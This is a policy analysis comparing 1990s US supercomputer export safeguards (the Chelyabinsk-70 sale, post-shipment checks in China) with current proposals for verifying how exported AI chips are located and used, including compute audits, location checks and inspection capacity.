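In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licences to sell supercomputers to Russia's atomic energy ministry, which had said it wanted such machines for environmental modelling. That September the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that the Hewlett-Packard computer would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Washington refused both applications.

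In February 1997 Mikhailov announced that the ministry had bought American supercomputers anyway. Silicon Graphics, which had acquired Cray Research the year before, had sold them without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. Press reports put the computers' capability at about 4,500 MTOPS. That was above the limit for unlicensed sales to military buyers but well within the limit for civilian ones, so the legality of the sale depended on who the customer was.

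Silicon Graphics sold computers to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The head of the company said that Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, and that the company had been naive. The Commerce Department had listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility in a 1995 handbook for exporters, and the institute's own website mentioned nuclear explosives, Johnston notes. The Justice Department was still investigating the company in January 1998. That July, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal sales to another Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

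The Chelyabinsk-70 case, which critics of supercomputer exports often cited, is weak evidence of how well safeguard plans worked, because the sale had no such plan. Nobody approved the users, kept logs for Americans to review or put a manufacturer's representative in the computer room. The sale relied on an honour system in which the seller vetted its own customer, and that system failed. Milhollin told Congress that without Mikhailov's boasting the sale would probably have stayed secret. When the companies did apply for licences, officials stopped the sales.

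Congress responded in November 1997 with a law requiring exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials then had ten days to demand a licence application. According to GAO, of 938 notices up to March 1999, officials let 828 go ahead without an application. They demanded applications for 101 and approved 16 of those, all with a safeguard plan. Few of these buyers had to accept a plan, even after Congress tightened the rules.

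### Visits in China

The same law required the Commerce Department to visit every such computer after delivery. These visits were hardest to carry out in China. In April 1997 the department's export chief had testified that 47 American supercomputers were in use there, though another account of the department's testimony that year gives 46. In January 1998 a Senate subcommittee's Republican majority complained that officials had carried out no pre-licence checks or post-shipment visits for supercomputers exported to China.

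William Schneider, who wrote the secret memorandum of 1985, told the Senate that the United States had made end-user verification in China routine in the 1980s and later abandoned it. But according to the U.S. House Select Committee, American officials had sought post-shipment visits since the early 1980s and China had refused on grounds of sovereignty. Schneider may have meant some other kind of check. If the committee is right, the United States has no earlier period of routine government inspection in China to return to.

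GAO reported in 1998 that Britain, Germany and France, like US rivals, did not let US officials make these visits, but that they carried out the checks themselves and passed on the results.

China agreed to visits in June 1998, but on conditions that the House committee thought made the agreement useless. American requests were not binding. A Chinese ministry would do the checking, US embassy staff could attend only by invitation, and no check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. The office responsible for issuing the necessary certificates reportedly had five staff.

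Of the computers exported in the law's first year, which ended in November 1998, officials had completed checks on 20 of 29 in India, 21 of 33 in Russia, 42 of 82 in Israel and one of 191 in China. Of the other Chinese machines, 105 had arrived before the June agreement, which was not retroactive, 82 had arrived later without the Chinese certificate required for a visit, and three were the subject of pending requests. American rules did not require exporters to obtain the certificate until February 1999. The department called it futile to ask for visits to the earlier machines.

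Officials could sometimes recover a computer even without the right to inspect it. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold one to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the machine went to Changsha instead. A Commerce Department official heard of the sale and inquired through the embassy in Beijing. China's trade ministry eventually said the real buyer was a company with military ties and the end-use statements were fictitious. The ministry refused to help recover the computer, but Sun got it back to the United States by November 1997.

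This was a diversion to the wrong owner, and nobody had to examine a program to establish it. Evidence about how China used the computers it kept is much weaker. The House committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but also wrote that information on their military use was limited. The judgement seems to rest more on China's motives and capabilities than on any observed case. Press reports in 1997 said that China had bought hundreds of machines just below the 2,000 MTOPS limit and added processors to exceed it. The auditors asked government agencies about such upgrades the following year, and the agencies had no evidence of any.

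Most of these computers were exported without a safeguard plan, so their records could not settle the question. Johnson (2000) told the Senate on behalf of GAO in May 2000 that the Commerce Department had still not visited the machines that reached China before the June 1998 agreement.

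## Applying the precedent to AI chips and cloud computing

People who write about AI chip policy often look for historical models, but few seem to have considered the supercomputer safeguards. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) come closest to citing them directly, in *Mind the Gap*, a paper on military uses of AI. They cite Daniels's history of the Soviet sales, but only to support the statement that the United States adopted export controls on high-performance computers in the 1970s, and they infer nothing from it about monitoring. They think governments should worry less about computing power and more about the data that goes into AI models.

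### The precedents that writers on AI prefer

Several writers cite other Cold War controls on computers. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, argue that CoCom often failed because its members could not track computers after they left the factory. They infer that tracking has to come before enforcement and favour a registry of AI chips. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, treats the MTOPS thresholds of the 1990s as a failure because buyers could combine weaker chips and officials had to keep raising the limits. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and expect China to be a more adept target.

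All three concentrate on whether goods crossed a border, whereas the safeguards dealt with what happened afterwards. Writers who deal with that problem for AI mostly turn to nuclear inspections. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic that, with preparation, checking AI chips would mostly raise problems that arms control has already solved. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite CoCom only as a precedent for banning transfers. For checking how chips are used, they point to missile treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the two resident inspectors at each American commercial nuclear plant.

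The nuclear record is longer and more public than the Cray record. But nuclear inspectors mostly count and measure material, whereas the supercomputer safeguards were an attempt to check computations. None of these writers compares the old job logs or resident staff with current methods, so the comparisons below are not theirs.

### Checking what a chip computes

GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* compares chip sales with cloud services and lists the seller's control over end use as "None at this stage" once a physical chip is sold. The supercomputer sales suggest that this lack of control results from the terms of sale. Under the strict plans, the manufacturer kept its own people, passwords and logs on a machine it no longer owned. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), current chip controls depend on the ability to verify end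 use after a sale but provide no means of doing so.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six check where chips are, two check who has them, and only two check what they are used for. Avellar and Grunewald rate how difficult the methods are to evade, based on their own judgement rather than tests. A "high" rating means that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find a method difficult to evade, and a "low" rating means that a moderately resourced buyer could defeat it alone.

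One of the two checks on use compares the buyer's declared purpose with its line of business, using company registers and annual reports. A small biology laboratory that orders a huge amount of computing would stand out. The method rates low because a buyer can set up a front company with a plausible business. For chip sales, the check also happens mainly before delivery, so it would not detect a later change of use.

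The other is an audit of how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer, and it rates medium. The auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used, and the running time. For example, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which each peak at 989 trillion operations per second, would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days at 40 percent of peak. Scher and colleagues would ban training a new model with more operations than that. The total does not show what the customer computed, so this audit is closest to the old monthly cap on processor time.

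The table pairs the old conditions with the nearest methods that Avellar and Grunewald rate.

| Supercomputer safeguard | Nearest present method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users | Enhanced checks on customers | Medium |
| Approved purpose | Line-of-business check | Low |
| Cap on processor time | Audit of computing supplied | Medium |
| Site visits | On-site inspection of chips | High, for location |
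| Manufacturer's staff on site | None | Not rated |
| Review of programs and data | None | Not rated |

The two missing methods could have revealed the most about a disguised program. Scher and colleagues propose reviving both in a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, after checking that its code used only permitted techniques. This resembles the Cray rule that staff had to certify a program before it could use the full machine.

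Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. A rerun could expose a job with an innocent name and a false description. Christidis could not have exposed such a job in Beijing from log entries alone. The draft also includes a hard control, which is to connect chips with slow cables. These could allow operators to run finished models but prevent training, which needs much faster connections between chips. But Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. A buyer of exported chips would have even less reason to accept these terms if its rivals had not accepted them.

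### Checking that the chips are there

AI chips are much easier to move than a Cray, which weighed several tons and needed a specially prepared room. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) cite a reported $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. Smugglers relabel shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that about 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand because they extrapolated from known cases.

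Inspectors still visit sites and compare serial numbers, much as Commerce Department officials did in the 1990s. A 2026 case shows how this can fail. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and the alleged conspirators set out non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

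These are allegations, but the method would have fooled any inspector who only read labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people they meet, look for tampered stickers and check that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a cryptographic key built into it. A replica would have been much less useful to India's weather centre, which needed a working Cray for its forecasts.

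Two newer methods would not require a visit. In one, officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or a similar office. In the other, trusted servers at known locations send a message to the chip and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods high, though an owner might fake a chip's location in the second by taking over a trusted server. Nvidia is developing a version of the second method for its Blackwell chips.

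The Chip Security Act, a US bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks for exported AI chips. It would address only the problem of chips being moved, though it would do this better than the supercomputer plans could have. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases.

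### Renting a computer from abroad

The strict supercomputer plan banned outside connections, and later versions allowed them only with permission. Cloud companies sell such connections. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip might rent the same kind of chip in another country. BIS can still restrict remote users as a condition of a chip licence. Americans may also need a licence to help train an AI model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country under a US arms embargo.

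The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over cloud access. The House of Representatives had passed it by February 2026, but Congress was still considering it in July. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The closest current equivalent of a supercomputer licence is the one BIS created on 13 January 2026 for Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat below the company's best. BIS began reviewing sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) sets out the terms. Exports to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and each chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States. The licensee must identify downstream users, disclose prospective remote users, restrict resale and prevent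 unauthorised remote access.

Most of the conditions on users resemble those that supercomputer buyers accepted in the 1990s. But the terms that Tang and Tran describe leave out most of the old means of checking compliance, including resident staff, regular review of logs and inspection of programs. Tang and Tran expect the conditions to be difficult to audit once the chips are in China, where owners can redirect them and the line between civilian and military work is blurred.

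The surviving safeguard plan requirement could supply some of those means if it applied to AI servers. Its wording leaves that unclear, and only BIS could settle the question. In at least one other context, officials have treated AI chips as parts for supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed in 2025 that the government considered exports of its H20 chip to violate restrictions on supercomputer end uses, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Those restrictions prohibit a use but do not require a safeguard plan. Tang and Tran mention no such plan among the H200 terms, so BIS probably does not routinely require one for AI chips.

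### Counting chips and counting sites

The precedent looks very small in number of machines. Cray had probably installed a few hundred large computers worldwide by the early 1990s, and American companies exported 191 supercomputers to China in the first year of the 1997 inspection law. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million chips.

Inspectors visit buildings, though, and one building can hold thousands of chips. A million H200s would fill 100 data centers of 10,000 chips each, or 1,000 data centers of 1,000 each. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so an inspection agency could try to inspect either number of sites. Posting two resident inspectors at each of the 100 larger sites, as at American nuclear plants, would take 200 people.

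The United States has far fewer than that. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. If they divided the work equally, each would make about 17 trips a year to visit 100 sites once, or about 167 to visit 1,000. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly restrict BIS, much as conditions restricted visits in 1998. In that first year, officials checked one of the 191 computers, so permission to enter limited checks much more than the number of machines did.

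This arithmetic covers only sites that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners may also have become more secretive, noting that China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking, in 2022.

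Small sites may not matter much if the aim is to prevent the training of very large models. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Small sites matter more if the aim is to prevent weapons work, because, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tax incentives or other support for small owners who move their chips into large data centers, which would leave fewer places to inspect.

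### Customers, spare parts and secrets

The weather center in New Delhi had one approved task and ran the same main programs repeatedly, whereas a commercial AI data center may serve thousands of customers whose work changes. The 1996 rules did provide for a similar variety of users and work at universities, where a committee approved each user and project. Cloud companies have an advantage over Cray because they already meter each customer's use for billing and can cut off access immediately.

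Forbidden uses are harder to define for AI chips than for Cray supercomputers. A weather program cannot design a warhead, but Khlaaf and colleagues describe how companies and armed forces adapt commercial AI models for surveillance and for choosing targets. An inspector could correctly approve every step of an ordinary chatbot's training and still have no control over how an army used the finished model elsewhere. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting the amount of training, whatever its purpose. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify what an existing one is doing. Limiting training works for a treaty on the size of models, but not for a licence that bars military use.

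The old plans also relied on the buyer needing the manufacturer, which did the repairs and controlled the spare parts. AI chips need much less maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or roughly five chips. An owner who lost access to spares could keep using the remaining chips for years. Nvidia says its location software cannot switch a chip off remotely.

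In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes a technical substitute in which BIS would allow larger exports of chips with security features. These might include an operating licence that the owner has to renew to keep the chip at full performance. Some of the features need years of development, and Burga would not rely on them in China or Russia because a determined government might get around them. His precedent is a 2016 rule on encrypted data, not the supercomputer licences.

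The seller's remaining leverage is over future purchases. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training, according to Grunewald and Fist. But a buyer has little reason to protect its chances of getting another licence if it cannot predict American policy. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, recounts that Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July and approved the H200 in December.

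The Chinese government is also limiting its dependence on American chips, much as India limited its dependence on American supercomputers with the Param. It has reportedly made some import approvals conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, and in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged security "backdoors" in the H20. Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring may shorten how long American firms have any influence. India's experience only partly supports this warning, because C-DAC began the Param before the dispute over a second Cray.

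Confidentiality is probably the most serious difference. Inspectors under the 1996 rules could read source code and data. This was intrusive for a weather service, but an AI company's code, training data and finished models may be most of what it owns, and a cloud provider also holds its customers' secrets. Baker suggests a log of chip activity that shows signs of any tampering, and others hope for checks that confirm a fact about a program without revealing the program. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a capable government. Until then, they think, either inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

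Checks on the quantity of computing are less intrusive, but they still reduce privacy. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted noted that a customer could split one large job among ten clusters to stay below a reporting threshold. Regulators might then have to set the threshold ten times lower, and providers would have to compare payments, timing and behaviour across accounts. Most of those affected would be lawful users, such as academics and start-ups. Some of the experts replied that a well-chosen threshold would still exempt nearly all of them, since ordinary research uses far less computing than training a leading model.
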